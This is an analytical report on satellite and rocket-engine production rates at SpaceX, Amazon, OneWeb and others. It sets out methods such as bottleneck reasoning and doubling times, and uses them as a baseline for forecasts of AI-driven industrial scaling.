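# Production rates of rocket engines and satellites as a baseline for industrial scaling

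## What a production rate measures and how to compare rates

A production rate is the number of finished units that leave a factory per unit of time, averaged over a stated period, such as satellites per week or rocket engines per year. These rates help in estimating how fast the output of space hardware would grow if AI could run the factories. Models of that growth need a starting level and a growth rate. The starting level is current factory output. The growth rate is harder to determine because people run today's factories, but the growth those factories have achieved provides a baseline for judging forecasts of faster growth.

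Transformative AI means AI that can do most of the work people do, with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. The term comes from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which originally defined it as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, according to Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*.

A satellite is a machine that operates in orbit, and a constellation is a group of satellites that work as one system. A rocket reaches orbit in stages. The booster, or first stage, lifts the rocket off the ground and drops away, and the upper stage continues to orbit. Each stage has one or more engines, which burn propellant to produce thrust. Falcon 9, the rocket that the American company SpaceX flies most, has nine Merlin engines on its booster and one on its upper stage. SpaceX's much larger Starship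 has 33 Raptor engines on its booster and six on its upper stage, which the company calls the ship. SpaceX lands and reuses Falcon 9 boosters but discards the upper stage on every flight.

### Launched, built, claimed and promised

People quote four different figures as if each were a production rate. From most to least trustworthy for an outsider, they are units launched, units built, claimed capacity and production targets.

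Launches are public, and anyone with tracking data can count what reaches orbit. The astronomer Jonathan McDowell keeps such a count, and SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its public share offering, lists his statistics among its sources. In 2024, according to the news site Teslarati, McDowell estimated that SpaceX had launched 7,001 satellites for Starlink, its internet constellation, and that 6,337 of them were working. Counting only the working satellites would understate the number of satellites launched by 9 percent.

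Launch counts can differ from production counts because some satellites wait in storage for a rocket, and others fail a test and never fly. Over several years these differences shrink, and the total number of satellites launched gives a minimum for the number built. For reusable hardware, the number of flights doesn't show how many units were built. SpaceX made 165 Falcon 9 flights in 2025, 157 of them on boosters that had flown before. Those flights used up 165 upper stages but needed only eight new boosters.

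The number of units built is the most useful figure for studying factories, but only the maker has the records. SpaceX told investors in a share filing that its plant in Redmond, Washington, averaged about 70 Starlink satellites a week from December 2025 to April 2026. Investors can sue a company that misleads them in such a filing, so it is better evidence than a remark at a conference. But the regulator does not vouch for the contents, as the filing's cover warns. SpaceX also restated the weekly figure as 3,640 a year "at full rate". That is 70 times 52, with no allowance for stoppages or model changes, so it treats a five-month average as something closer to a capacity.

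Capacity is the rate a factory is said to be able to reach, whether or not it has done so. In May 2026 Amazon vice-president Rajeev Badyal said that the company could now produce "tens of satellites a week" for Leo, its rival to Starlink. GeekWire, which reported the remark, put the number of Leo satellites in orbit at a little more than 300. By about the end of July the number was "close to 400", according to Amazon's chief executive, whom GeekWire quoted. The number in orbit had therefore grown by at most ten a week. Nobody outside Amazon can tell whether Badyal was right, but he may well have been, since a shortage of rockets could have held launches to that rate even if the factory was producing more.

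Rockets also have capacities, and a common mistake is to estimate the mass they deliver by multiplying capacity by the number of flights. Falcon 9 can lift about 23 tonnes to low orbit, so 165 flights at full capacity would deliver about 3,800 tonnes. On its earnings call for the second quarter of 2026, SpaceX (2026) said its Falcon rockets actually deliver roughly 2,500 tons a year. Much of the gap arises because the 23-tonne figure assumes that the rocket saves no fuel for landing its booster, and SpaceX nearly always lands it.

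A target is a rate that the maker says it will reach later, so no one can verify it until then. On the same call, SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, looked forward to more than a million tons a year with Starship and potentially ten million. Fortune (2026) reported this as growth in Starship's launch capacity from 2,500 tons a year. In the transcript, the 2,500 tons is what Falcon already delivers, so the comparison is between Falcon's actual rate and a target for Starship, which had yet to put a working Starlink into its operational orbit.

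*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, gives an example of how to discount a production target. It looks at RoboFab, a factory where the company Agility makes somewhere between 150 and 500 humanoid robots a year against a stated target of 10,000. The report assumes that the finished factory would reach 60 percent of the target. This is a guess, but a more useful one than 100 percent or zero. Even to reach 60 percent, RoboFab would have to multiply its present output by at least 12.

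### Why the slowest step sets the rate

A production line is a row of stations. At each station, workers or machines do a fixed set of tasks on one unit and pass it on. Suppose a satellite line has four stations, which take two hours to assemble the frame, three to install the electronics, five to fit antennas and solar panels, and four to test the result. Each satellite spends at least 14 hours on the line. Once the line is full, a satellite comes off the end every five hours, because the slowest station takes five hours per satellite. Running day and night, the factory makes about 34 a week.

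The antenna station is the bottleneck, the step that limits the rate of the whole line. If engineers cut the electronics work from three hours to one, the factory still makes 34 a week. If they add a second antenna station, they double capacity at that step but raise output by only 25 percent, to 42 a week, because testing, at four hours, is now the slowest step.

Units that have entered the line but not left it are work in progress. If the early stations keep running at their own pace, a satellite arrives at the antenna station every three hours but leaves only every five, so more than 20 are waiting there after a week. The floor would look crowded and busy, but none of those satellites counts towards the production rate, which is one reason photographs of full factory halls are weak evidence of output.

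Parts from outside suppliers limit a line in the same way. Denain and Rivière compared the world's output of each robot component with the number that one humanoid needs. Cameras are plentiful, at seven billion a year. Precision reducers, the gear units that let a small motor move a heavy limb, are scarce. Suppliers make about three million of the planetary type a year, and each humanoid needs six, so production cannot exceed about 500,000 humanoids a year until suppliers make more. Reaching even that limit would require robot makers to get every planetary reducer in the world.

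AI's effect on production rates depends heavily on which step is slowest. *Introduction to "The Economics of Transformative AI"* describes a shift from an economy in which human intelligence is the bottleneck to one in which intelligence is abundant. In a factory, removing one bottleneck exposes the next, which may have little to do with intelligence. For example, SpaceX sends new engines to McGregor, Texas, where it says it has 15 test stands, for acceptance tests, the firings each engine must pass before it flies. If finished engines were already queuing for a stand, AI that doubled the speed of machining and assembly would only lengthen the queue until SpaceX built more stands or shortened the test.

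### Doubling time

To compare growth across products as different as satellites and engines, it helps to ask how long each rate takes to double. Suppose a factory's rate rises from r1 to r2 over a time t, growing by a constant percentage. If T is the doubling time, the factory fits t/T doublings into that period, so r2 = r1 × 2^(t/T). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

T = t × ln 2 / ln(r2/r1)

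where ln is the natural logarithm and ln 2 is about 0.693. An invented factory that built 200 satellites in 2022 and 500 in 2025 grew 2.5-fold in three years. The logarithm of 2.5 is 0.916, so T = 3 × 0.693 / 0.916, or 2.27 years. The factory doubled its output about every 27 months, which is the same as growing 36 percent a year.

Some authors give an annual multiplier instead of a doubling time, and the same change in growth can look much larger in one measure than in the other. In the figures that Denain and Rivière collected on wartime production, the annual growth of American fighter plane output rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold in the Second World War. They measure acceleration as the ratio of the two multipliers, which is about 2.2. The doubling time fell from 37 months to eight, a factor of more than four. Both measures are correct, but a twofold acceleration in the multiplier does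 not mean that the doubling time halved.

The formula uses only two readings, so T doesn't reflect how output changed between them. If the hypothetical factory had jumped to 490 satellites in 2023 and then almost stopped growing, T would still be 27 months. The easiest way to guard against this is to add a third reading.

Small starting numbers distort growth rates more. Badyal's "tens of satellites a week" was up from one a month just over a year earlier, according to GeekWire. If "tens" means 20, Amazon's rate doubled about every two months. At that pace, the company would be building more than 300,000 satellites a month after two more years. The comparison further overstates growth because it sets a claimed capacity against what was presumably actual output. Any factory that starts from almost nothing has a very short doubling time in its first year, which reflects the start-up and is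 a poor guide to later growth.

Denain and Rivière had the same problem when projecting humanoid production from a small base. They estimate that makers built about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. Output of robotic arms, an old industry that makes 570,000 units a year, doubles about every eight years. Extending the humanoid trend gives about 75 million units a year by 2031. They do not trust this projection, because going from a few hundred units to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million, and because most buyers so far want humanoids for research or marketing. In their own scenario, the doubling time lengthens to nine months by the end of 2027. They also put more weight on four-legged robots, whose makers start from a larger base and sell to customers who have a use for them.

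Short periods cause a different problem because they magnify errors in the ratio r2/r1. Suppose a factory makes a steady 480 satellites a year, or 120 a quarter, but a late delivery moves ten of them from one quarter to the next. The recorded output is then 110 and 130, and the formula with t at three months gives a doubling time of about a year. The error in the ratio is divided by the time between readings, so a 10 percent error shifts the estimated annual growth by roughly 2 percentage points when the readings are five years apart and by roughly 40 when they are three months apart.

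When a factory changes models, whether its output has grown can depend on the unit of measurement. Suppose the hypothetical factory replaces its 300-kilogram satellite with a 900-kilogram one after 2025 and builds 250 a year instead of 500. The number of satellites it builds each year halves, but their total mass rises by half, from 150 to 225 tonnes.

### Satellites, tonnes, kilowatts or data

Most redesigns are less abrupt, and their effect is easier to miss. If the satellite in the 2022 to 2025 example had also doubled in mass from 0.3 to 0.6 tonnes, while its solar panels went from 3 to 9 kilowatts and its data capacity rose from 20 to 100 gigabits per second, the same factory would have four doubling times. One would be for the number of satellites produced, and the others for their total mass, power and data capacity.

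| Output counted in | 2022 | 2025 | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | 200 | 500 | 2.5-fold | 27 months |
| Tonnes | 60 | 300 | 5-fold | 16 months |
| Kilowatts of solar power | 600 | 4,500 | 7.5-fold | 12 months |
| Terabits per second | 4 | 50 | 12.5-fold | 10 months |

The lower rows combine two kinds of progress, faster production and more capacity per satellite. SpaceX reports that the cost of manufacturing one gigabit per second of Starlink capacity fell about threefold between its first broadband satellites and the current V2 Mini model. Internet subscribers have no reason to care how much of that came from the production line, but the distinction matters when estimating how fast factories can expand. SpaceX says that its planned AI compute satellites, which would carry data-centre processors in orbit, will at first each need about five times the solar array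 output of its next Starlink design. A production line that switched from that Starlink design to the same number of compute satellites per year would raise its output in kilowatts about fivefold without building satellites any faster.

Tonnes of finished hardware per year, or mass throughput, come closest to measuring the physical work, including the metal to shape, the floor space and the launch capacity needed afterwards. They also allow a rough comparison between a satellite plant and a car plant. But tonnage can fall as a design improves, because aerospace engineers try to remove mass. According to SpaceX, each Raptor 3 engine saves nearly a ton of vehicle mass compared with earlier versions, and a Starship has 39 engines, so a factory that built the improved rocket at the same rate would produce fewer tonnes per year. Counting units avoids this problem and works well while the design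 stays the same. Engine and stage designs can go unchanged for years, but satellite designs seldom do.

The choice of unit can also determine whether a growth rate can be calculated at all. SpaceX has a long-term goal of putting 100 gigawatts of AI computing into orbit each year, with the first such satellites expected in 2028 at the earliest. Its current rate in gigawatts is zero, so no number of doublings would reach the goal. Mass allows a comparison with current launches. SpaceX assumes 100 kilowatts of computing per tonne, so the goal would require launching a million tonnes a year, or 10,000 flights of a Starship that carries 100 tonnes. A million tonnes is 400 times the 2,500 tons a year that Falcon rockets deliver now, an increase of between eight and nine doublings.

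## Starlink satellite manufacturing since 2019

SpaceX launched its first batch of Starlink satellites in 2019. At the end of March 2026 it had about 9,600 working, roughly three quarters of all active satellites that can manoeuvre. It builds them in Redmond, near Seattle. No other satellite factory has run at high volume for so long, so Redmond offers the best evidence of how fast output grows once a factory is past its start-up.

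### Through the Redmond plant

SpaceX has never published a station-by-station account of the production line. In its share filing, the company lists the plant's products as the satellite's body, or bus, and its antennas, thrusters, solar arrays and lasers. Other details of the line have to be inferred from what is generally known about such hardware.

A Starlink satellite begins as circuit boards, which are assembled mostly by machines in any modern electronics factory. Machines place chips on the board, an oven melts the solder, and cameras check for faults. Boards also make up much of the phased-array antenna, a flat panel of many small transmitters that steers a radio beam by shifting the timing of each transmitter's signal. The lasers that pass data between satellites are harder to make in quantity because each needs optics that can stay pointed at another moving satellite. SpaceX had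 more than 23,000 of these lasers in orbit by March 2026. Current satellites carry three each, so at 70 satellites a week the plant needs 210 working lasers a week, or almost 11,000 a year.

For the solar arrays, workers or machines fix cells to thin panels, wire them together and fold them flat. All the components are then attached to the bus. At 70 satellites a week, one has to leave the plant every 2.4 hours if the line never stops, and more often if it stops at night. In 2020 the interval was about six hours. Long tests are expensive at this rate because the plant needs room and equipment for every satellite being tested, which would mean 70 at once if each test took a week. After testing, SpaceX ships the satellites to the launch site and stacks them flat in the nose of a Falcon 9.

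SpaceX makes all the assemblies on its list in-house, but not all of their components. It designs its own chips and has other companies manufacture them. It also plans to start making solar cells in Texas, which suggests that it has been buying at least some of its cells.

It is much less clear how much of the line is automated. SpaceX describes "automotive-style production lines", which could mean robots or people working at fixed stations. Its engineering rules call for automating last, after deleting unnecessary parts and steps and speeding up those that remain. SpaceX promises "high rate, automated production" for its future AI satellites, but makes no such claim for its current ones. The number of workers would help settle this, but as GeekWire noted, SpaceX does not disclose how many of its 22,000 employees work at Redmond. Without that number, outsiders cannot calculate satellites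 per worker or how much labour AI and robots would have to replace.

### Production rates from 2020 to 2026

In the summer of 2020, a little over a year after the first Starlink launch, SpaceX told the US Federal Communications Commission that it was building 120 satellites a month. Later figures come from the research firm Quilty Space and SpaceX's share filing. The table converts all these figures to weekly rates and adds launches for comparison.

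| Period | Figure as given | Per week | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2020 | 120 a month | 28 | Satellites built, according to SpaceX |
| 2024 | 2,880 in the year | 55 | Satellites built, estimated by Quilty |
| 2025 | About 3,100 in the year | 60 | Satellites launched |
| December 2025 to April 2026 | About 70 a week | 70 | Satellites built, according to SpaceX |
| April 2026 | Over 4,000 a year | 77 or more | Production rate, estimated by Quilty |
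| January to June 2026 | 1,589 in six months | 61 | Satellites launched |

The two figures for spring 2026 differ by about 10 percent, but both could be right. SpaceX's 70 a week is an average over five months. If output rose steadily from 63 a week in December to 77 in April, the average would be 70 and the latest rate would be about 4,000 a year. Quilty may instead have estimated how many satellites the line could build in a full year without stoppages. No public information shows which explanation is correct. SpaceX's figure is safer to use because it is based on satellites already built.

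Quilty's estimate for 2024 is harder to accept as a count of satellites built. Only about 2,000 Starlinks reached orbit that year, so almost 900 would have gone into storage or failed. A stock of 900 would have covered 15 weeks of launches at the 2025 rate, which is possible but large for a company short of network capacity. The estimate is also exactly 240 a month, so Quilty may have multiplied a monthly rate by twelve. The estimate is probably closer to the plant's capacity than to its output.

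SpaceX has not given a production rate since April, but the size of the constellation gives a rough idea of it. On its August earnings call, SpaceX reported roughly 10,200 working satellites at the end of June. In mid-September, Musk wrote of an "11,000 satellite constellation" in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Starlink V3 deployment begins* (2026). Taken literally, these figures mean a net gain of 73 satellites a week over the summer. But Musk's number is round and may include satellites still climbing to their working orbits, so it is weak evidence that the factory sped up.

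### Why launches fall short of production

If the Redmond factory had kept building 70 satellites a week through the first half of 2026, it would have finished about 1,810. SpaceX launched 1,589 in that period, or 12 percent fewer.

The most likely reason is a lack of rockets. SpaceX flew 40 Falcons in the first quarter of 2026, compared with about 41 Falcon 9s a quarter in 2025 (165 in total). Falcon's capacity to launch satellites had therefore stopped growing, while the factory's output was probably still rising. Some of the missing satellites may also be V3s, a new model that flies only on Starship. In the summer, SpaceX tested V3s on a Starship flight that ended in the ocean, so a count of objects in orbit would not include them.

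The astronomer Jonathan McDowell independently counted 7,001 Starlinks launched by some point in 2024, which allows a check over a longer period. Adding the launches of 2025 and the first half of 2026 gives a total of about 11,700, excluding any from late 2024. Since 10,200 were working in June 2026, at least 1,500 had failed, left orbit or not yet entered service.

Replacing satellites that leave service will take up a growing share of production. SpaceX estimates that its satellites last three to five years and says that it often brings them down early. A constellation stops growing when as many satellites leave it each year as join it, and its size then equals the yearly launch rate times the average lifetime. If SpaceX launched all 3,640 satellites that Redmond can build each year, the constellation would level off at about 18,200 satellites with five-year lives, or at about 10,900, roughly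 its present size, with three-year lives. Growth in the number of satellites in orbit therefore does not reliably measure growth in production, since a factory can run at a record rate while the constellation stays the same size.

### How much the satellites weigh

Satellite mass has changed more than the satellite count, but the published mass figures need checking. The first production model, V1, weighed about 260 kilograms. Trade reports give both 800 and 575 kilograms for its successor, the V2 Mini, which SpaceX began launching in 2023. The higher figure dates from the model's introduction and the lower one is for a lightened version, but reports often do not specify the version.

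SpaceX's launch totals are consistent with an average mass of 575 kilograms for the Starlink satellites it launches now, and they rule out 800. On the August call, SpaceX reported delivering 1,041 tonnes to orbit in the first half of 2026. Dividing by 1,589 satellites gives 655 kilograms each, which is an upper limit because the total includes customers' payloads. At 575 kilograms each, the Starlinks would account for 914 tonnes and leave 127 for everyone else, which is plausible given that SpaceX said most of the mass was its own. The totals for 2025 also allow 575 kilograms. SpaceX launched over 2,200 tonnes that year, and 3,100 satellites at that mass would make up about 1,800 of them.

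Starship's capacity sets a similar limit on the mass of a V3 satellite. SpaceX designed the current Starship to carry 100 tonnes and expects it to hold up to 60 V3s, so each can weigh at most 1.67 tonnes if both figures are right. At the two tonnes often quoted for V3, 60 satellites would weigh 120 tonnes. Until SpaceX publishes a mass, 1.67 tonnes is best treated as an upper limit. This is nearly three times the mass of a current V2 Mini.

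### Doubling times

These masses allow three doubling times to be calculated, each from August 2020 to February 2026, the midpoint of SpaceX's five-month average. The data capacities are more approximate. SpaceX said in 2019 that 60 of its first satellites would provide one terabit per second, or about 17 gigabits per second each. A V3 satellite should provide one terabit per second, ten times as much as the current generation according to Telecompaper's *SpaceX completes Starship mission to launch first Starlink V3 satellites*, so a V2 Mini provides about 100 gigabits per second.

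| Yearly output | August 2020 | February 2026 | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | 1,440 | 3,640 | 2.5-fold | 4.1 years |
| Tonnes | 370 | 2,090 | 5.6-fold | 2.2 years |
| Terabits per second | 24 | 364 | 15-fold | 1.4 years |

The table's figure of 364 terabits per second of capacity added a year is roughly consistent with SpaceX's reported totals. The company put the constellation's total capacity at over 700 terabits per second at the end of March 2026 and at roughly 800 three months later, a gain of up to 100 in the quarter, or 400 a year.

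The first doubling time falls only to 3.8 years with Quilty's figure of 4,000 satellites a year for April 2026, and rises to about 4.4 years if the 3,100 satellites launched in 2025 are used in place of a production figure. A doubling time of four years is therefore fairly solid for the number of satellites, and the table of rates shows no sign that growth has been speeding up.

The doubling time for mass is less useful for forecasting because nearly half the growth in tonnes came from the one-time replacement of V1 with the V2 Mini. Since then the satellite has become lighter, so tonnage has grown more slowly than the count. The tonnage reaching orbit may not be growing at all, since 1,041 tons in half a year is a yearly rate of about 2,080, slightly below the total for 2025. Musk's figure of "roughly 2,500 tons a year" for Falcon, from the same call, seems high compared with either number.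 About two thirds of the growth in data capacity came from better satellites and one third from building more of them.

The four-year doubling time probably does not measure how fast a satellite factory can grow. SpaceX had no reason to build satellites much faster than Falcon could launch them, and it could raise the network's capacity more cheaply by improving the design. A factory with unlimited launches and money might have doubled its output sooner, though nobody has tested this.

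### What V3 does to the line

The change to V3 will test this, because Starship should relieve the shortage of launches. Starship has already carried the first 26 V3s to orbit. V3s are also much bigger than V2 Minis, and SpaceX's cost figures give some idea of how much more work each one takes.

Manufacturing cost per gigabit fell threefold from V1 to V2 Mini, and SpaceX expects a ninefold fall from V1 to V3. A gigabit of V3 capacity should therefore cost a third as much as one from a V2 Mini. Each V3 has ten times the capacity of a V2 Mini, so it should cost about 3.3 times as much to build. If cost roughly tracks the labour, parts and machine time that go into a satellite, a factory with the same resources would build about 21 V3s a week instead of 70 V2 Minis. It would produce 70 percent fewer satellites but three times the data capacity. The total mass of its output would fall slightly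 if each V3 weighs as much as the rocket allows.

Musk wants more than that. On the August call he said that V3s would noticeably improve the service once about 1,000 were in orbit, which he expected around the second quarter of 2027. To get there by mid-May, SpaceX would have to launch about 30 a week from the end of September 2026. By cost, 30 V3s are equivalent to 100 V2 Minis, and Redmond was building 70 V2 Minis a week in the spring. SpaceX would therefore have to do about 43 percent more work even if it stopped building V2 Minis, and it plans to keep launching them. If it also kept building 70 V2 Minis a week, the total would be equivalent to 170, or 2.4 times the spring workload. Doubling even the tonnage took about two years on average and included a change of model. SpaceX could meet Musk's date with a smaller increase if it had already stockpiled V3s.

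The factory layout also has to change. A larger satellite needs wider stations, stronger lifting gear and bigger test equipment, so some of the existing floor will hold fewer units. Starship uses a dispenser that pushes satellites out one after another through a slot, instead of carrying them in a Falcon-style stack. In 2027 SpaceX plans to begin launching V2 Mobile, a new satellite for mobile phones, with about 50 on each Starship. The company will then be building at least three models at once, and it will lose some of the advantage of repetition if they share stations.

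The longer-term target implies far higher production rates. In his September post, reported by 24/7 Wall St., Musk wrote that V3 would ultimately deliver more than 100 times the bandwidth of the current constellation. A hundred times the current 800 terabits per second is 80,000 terabits per second, the capacity of 80,000 V3s. Replacing them as they wore out would take 16,000 satellites a year if each lasted five years, or about 27,000 if each lasted three. That is four to seven times the number Redmond now builds each year, and each V3 takes about three times as much work.

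### The AI computing satellites and the Texas expansion

SpaceX's plan for AI computing satellites would need a different scale of factory. In its share filing, SpaceX expected the first ones, due in 2028 at the earliest, to supply 100 kilowatts of computing power each. By August, Musk had moved the date forward, saying on the earnings call that launches would start in 2027 with a satellite called Starmind, built around the Vera Rubin NVL72, a computer with 72 Nvidia AI processors.

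SpaceX's long-term goal is 100 gigawatts of satellites a year, but it believes 10 gigawatts a year would make an attractive business. At 100 kilowatts per satellite, 10 gigawatts would require 100,000 satellites a year, or about 1,900 a week, which is 27 times Redmond's rate. Reaching 100 gigawatts would require a million satellites a year, or one every 32 seconds.

Larger satellites would reduce the number needed. In October, SatNews' *SpaceX Unveils 250 kW Starlink Gen3 AI Satellites Featuring 10 Tbps Throughput* (2026) reported a design with two and a half times the power of those first AI satellites and ten times the data capacity of a V3. At 250 kilowatts each, 100 gigawatts would take 400,000 satellites a year. Musk's hundredfold increase in bandwidth would need only 8,000 satellites at ten terabits each. But a satellite with a 250-kilowatt power system would be much larger, so the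 manufacturing work would fall by less than the number of satellites.

SpaceX argues that the AI satellite will be a modification of V3, whose core design is finished. The company would remove much of the radio equipment and add processors, far larger radiators to shed their heat, and solar arrays with about five times the output of V3's. If the first AI satellites produce 100 kilowatts, a V3 produces about 20. On the production line, antenna stations would have less work per satellite, while the stations that assemble and fold solar arrays would have several times more, even before any increase in the number of satellites built. Production would also depend on the supply of solar cells and chips.

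Testing could become the slowest step. Because processors will not be repaired in orbit, SpaceX intends to run its computing hardware extensively on the ground first to catch chips that fail early. It has not said how long these tests will last. If each test took a week at full power and SpaceX built 10 gigawatts of satellites a year, the processors for about 1,900 satellites would be under test at any moment, drawing 190 megawatts. That is close to the 210 megawatts of the first cluster at COLOSSUS II, one of SpaceX's largest data centres. At 100 gigawatts a year, testing would draw 1.9 gigawatts, more than all the computing capacity SpaceX had in mid-2026. A one-day test would cut these numbers by a factor of seven.

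SpaceX plans to build the AI satellites at its plant in Bastrop, Texas, which opened in 2023 and which it expected to more than double in size during 2026. The expansion also adds solar cells and ground antennas. *Тут собирают спутники Starlink* (Jin, 2026), a Russian technology news item, reported in August that a new stage of the work would take a year. Its title, which means "Starlink satellites are assembled here", is misleading because Bastrop currently makes mainly the equipment that customers put on their roofs.

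Making that equipment is still relevant experience. Each customer's terminal contains a phased-array antenna, and SpaceX says that Bastrop produces tens of thousands of kits a day. The claim is believable at the low end, because the company gained 1.7 million subscribers in the second quarter of 2026, or almost 19,000 a day. SpaceX has also cut the average cost of making a kit by 59 percent since 2022. So it already makes one kind of space-related electronics in volumes far beyond anything in satellite production. Terminals are small, though, and unlike satellites in orbit, they can be returned if they are faulty.

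An AI computing satellite has more in common with a data-centre rack. Musk said that SpaceX would install the same simplified computer on the ground and in orbit, so computer production could grow without waiting for rockets. The solar arrays, radiators and final assembly would have no such use on the ground. If the construction that Jin describes takes the full year, it will finish around August 2027. That would leave about four months to install equipment, train workers and ship a first Starmind from the new space before the end of 2027, the year Musk named.

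## Satellite factories at OneWeb, Amazon and smaller makers

Amazon says it now builds about 27 satellites a week at its plant in Kirkland, next to Redmond, compared with SpaceX's 70. Other American and European makers have been much slower or have built much smaller satellites, even though satellite assembly lines have existed for about thirty years.

### Iridium

In the 1990s the electronics company Motorola developed Iridium, a constellation of 66 satellites for handheld telephones. Hatlelid and Casey's *The Iridium System* presented Motorola's relatively high-volume production as one reason the system would be affordable. Until then, a satellite had normally stayed in one place while technicians came to it. Motorola instead moved each satellite from station to station, like a car on an assembly line.

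In Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Iridium*, Motorola's Bary Bertiger said that an Iridium satellite took 4.3 days to build, down from several months. SpaceDaily reported in 1997 that it took just under 25 days. Both figures can be right if each satellite spent about 25 days on the line and one was finished every 4.3 days, with about six in progress at a time.

One satellite every 4.3 days is 1.6 a week, or 85 a year. Iridium launched 72 satellites in about a year from May 1997, which fits that rate. If Bertiger meant working days, the rate was nearer 60 a year and some of the 72 must have come from storage.

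Motorola built 98 Iridium satellites. Iridium began its telephone service in November 1998 and went bankrupt nine months later, and the production line had no other customer. Thales Alenia Space led construction of the next generation, which began launching in 2017.

### OneWeb's plant in Florida

OneWeb planned a constellation of about 650 internet satellites of about 150 kilograms each. In 2019, it and Airbus opened a factory near Kennedy Space Center designed to build up to two satellites a day. SpaceNews, apparently describing this plant, reported that turning parts into a finished satellite took two weeks. Automated vehicles carried modules to the assembly stations, and each satellite then spent two days in one of 32 test chambers.

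Those chambers could in principle test 16 satellites a day, eight times what the line produced. Even if loading and cooling a chamber took several more days, testing probably did not limit production.

Two satellites a day is ten a week if the factory closes at weekends and 14 if it doesn't. In 2021, its busiest year, OneWeb launched 284 satellites, or 5.5 a week. The factory may have reached two a day for a while, but it can't have held that rate for long, because it would have finished the whole constellation in little more than a year. OneWeb's bankruptcy in 2020 interrupted the work, and in 2022 the war in Ukraine ended its launches on Russian rockets.

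The last launches needed for global coverage took place in 2023. Airbus then bought OneWeb's share of the factory, which already had some other work, including 42 satellite bodies for an American military constellation. When OneWeb's owner, Eutelsat, ordered replacement satellites, Airbus set up a new line for them in Toulouse, France. SatNews' *Amazon Leo Scheduled to Launch 40 Satellites on ULA Vulcan Rocket* (2026) carries a November headline about Eutelsat preparing 32 of them for launch at the end of that month, more than three years after the original constellation was essentially complete.

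### Amazon's plant in Kirkland

Amazon raised its targets for the Kirkland factory, which serves its Leo constellation (formerly Project Kuiper), before it had built anything there. In 2022 an Amazon executive spoke of one to three satellites a day, according to GeekWire. By November of that year the figure was four, according to SatNews' *Amazon's new Project Kuiper facility will increase satellite manufacturing* (2022). When the factory opened in April 2024, Amazon put its peak capacity at five a day.

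Production started slowly. *Amazon builds 1,000th satellite, says space internet service is weeks away* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October that the first 27 satellites took six months. This makes it hard to accept Amazon's statement in May 2026 that the plant had been making one a month "just over a year ago". Amazon flew three missions between April and July 2025, each carrying more than 20 satellites, so one a month can only describe an earlier period or a very slow month.

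Stanciuc gives the current rate as 27 satellites a week, while Olivier (2026), in *Amazon a fabriqué 1.000 satellites pour concurrencer Starlink*, describes the same number as the factory's capacity. Amazon's totals don't show which is right. The first 27 satellites flew in April 2025, so the plant built the other 970 or so of its first thousand in roughly 80 weeks, an average of 12 a week. If it is now building 27 a week, it must have reached that rate recently.

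Eight more weeks at 27 satellites a week would have brought the total to about 1,200 by early December. Amazon (2026) said then that it had built more than 1,000 satellites and more than a third of its first generation of 3,232. A third is 1,077, so the plant had averaged at least ten a week since the October announcement, but Amazon has published nothing showing that it averaged 27.

If the figure of 27 satellites a week is accurate, the Kirkland factory has come close to its design capacity two and a half years after opening. That capacity is five satellites a day, or 25 in a five-day week and 35 in a seven-day week.

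This required faster testing. Amazon reported in 2024 that it had cut test time for each satellite from months to days. At 27 satellites a week, two-month tests would have meant testing more than 230 at once.

Amazon planned 200 manufacturing jobs at the plant, which allows a rough estimate of output per worker. SpaceX has not provided a comparable figure for Redmond. If Amazon still employed only 200 people at Kirkland, 27 satellites a week would be about seven per worker per year. It has probably hired more since, and the estimate leaves out everyone who makes parts elsewhere, including at 190 suppliers in Washington state alone.

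### Was the factory or the rocket too slow?

When Amazon announced its 1,000th satellite in October, it had 396 in orbit. About 600 were on the ground, nearly two years' supply at its first-year launch pace of 304 satellites. GeekWire reported in spring 2026 that Amazon had planned to double that pace in the second year, but it added about 130 in the next seven months, a slower pace than in the first year.

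Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket exploded on its pad in May 2026, and a nozzle fault had grounded United Launch Alliance's Vulcan. Vulcan returned to flight on 15 November but lost all 40 Amazon satellites it was carrying. An Ariane 6 launch nine days later brought the number of Amazon satellites in orbit to roughly 432, according to *Arianespace launches 36 Amazon satellites after Vulcan failure* (Rojas, 2026). Of these failures, Vulcan's matter most because Amazon had booked it to carry nearly half of its first-generation satellites.

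So launch is the bottleneck today, but it does not explain the whole delay. Amazon's licence from the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) required 1,616 satellites in orbit by 30 July 2026. Amazon had built fewer than 1,000 by then, so it would have missed the deadline by more than 600 satellites even with unlimited rockets. Advanced Television's *Impressive Starlink deployment rate* (2026) reports that when Amazon asked for a two-year extension, it blamed its launch providers and pointed to the substantial manufacturing it had completed.

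With hundreds of satellites in storage, Amazon may have little reason to speed up its factory in 2026. That explanation is less convincing for the first year, when the first full launch slipped from late 2024 to April 2025. Amazon had booked that launch on an Atlas V, a rocket with a long record, and the factory was still taking six months to make enough satellites to fill one rocket.

The FCC waived the July deadline on 5 June despite SpaceX's opposition. In exchange, satellites that Amazon launches after the deadline lose their radio spectrum priority and must avoid interfering with Starlink. The penalty lasts until March 2028, or until October 2027 if Amazon can show that it has built the satellites and secured the launches. The final deadline for all 3,232 satellites is still 30 July 2029. Canales (2026) calculated in *Without Vulcan, Amazon Leo's Booked Launches Can't Finish the Constellation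 by 2029* that the launches Amazon has booked with other companies could not carry the remaining satellites in time, even if every flight left on schedule.

To meet the 2029 deadline, Amazon needs to put about 20 satellites a week into orbit from now on, more than three times its first-year average. Its factory would need to build about 16 a week, because Amazon has already built some satellites that it hasn't launched.

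### Smaller makers and military orders

Planet, which photographs the Earth from orbit, built satellites in large numbers by making them tiny. Its Doves weigh about five kilograms, and in 2018 it said its San Francisco workshop could build up to 40 a week. Planet launched more than 130 in 2017, or 2.6 a week. More recently it has launched replacements in batches of 36. At the claimed capacity, the workshop could build a batch in less than a week.

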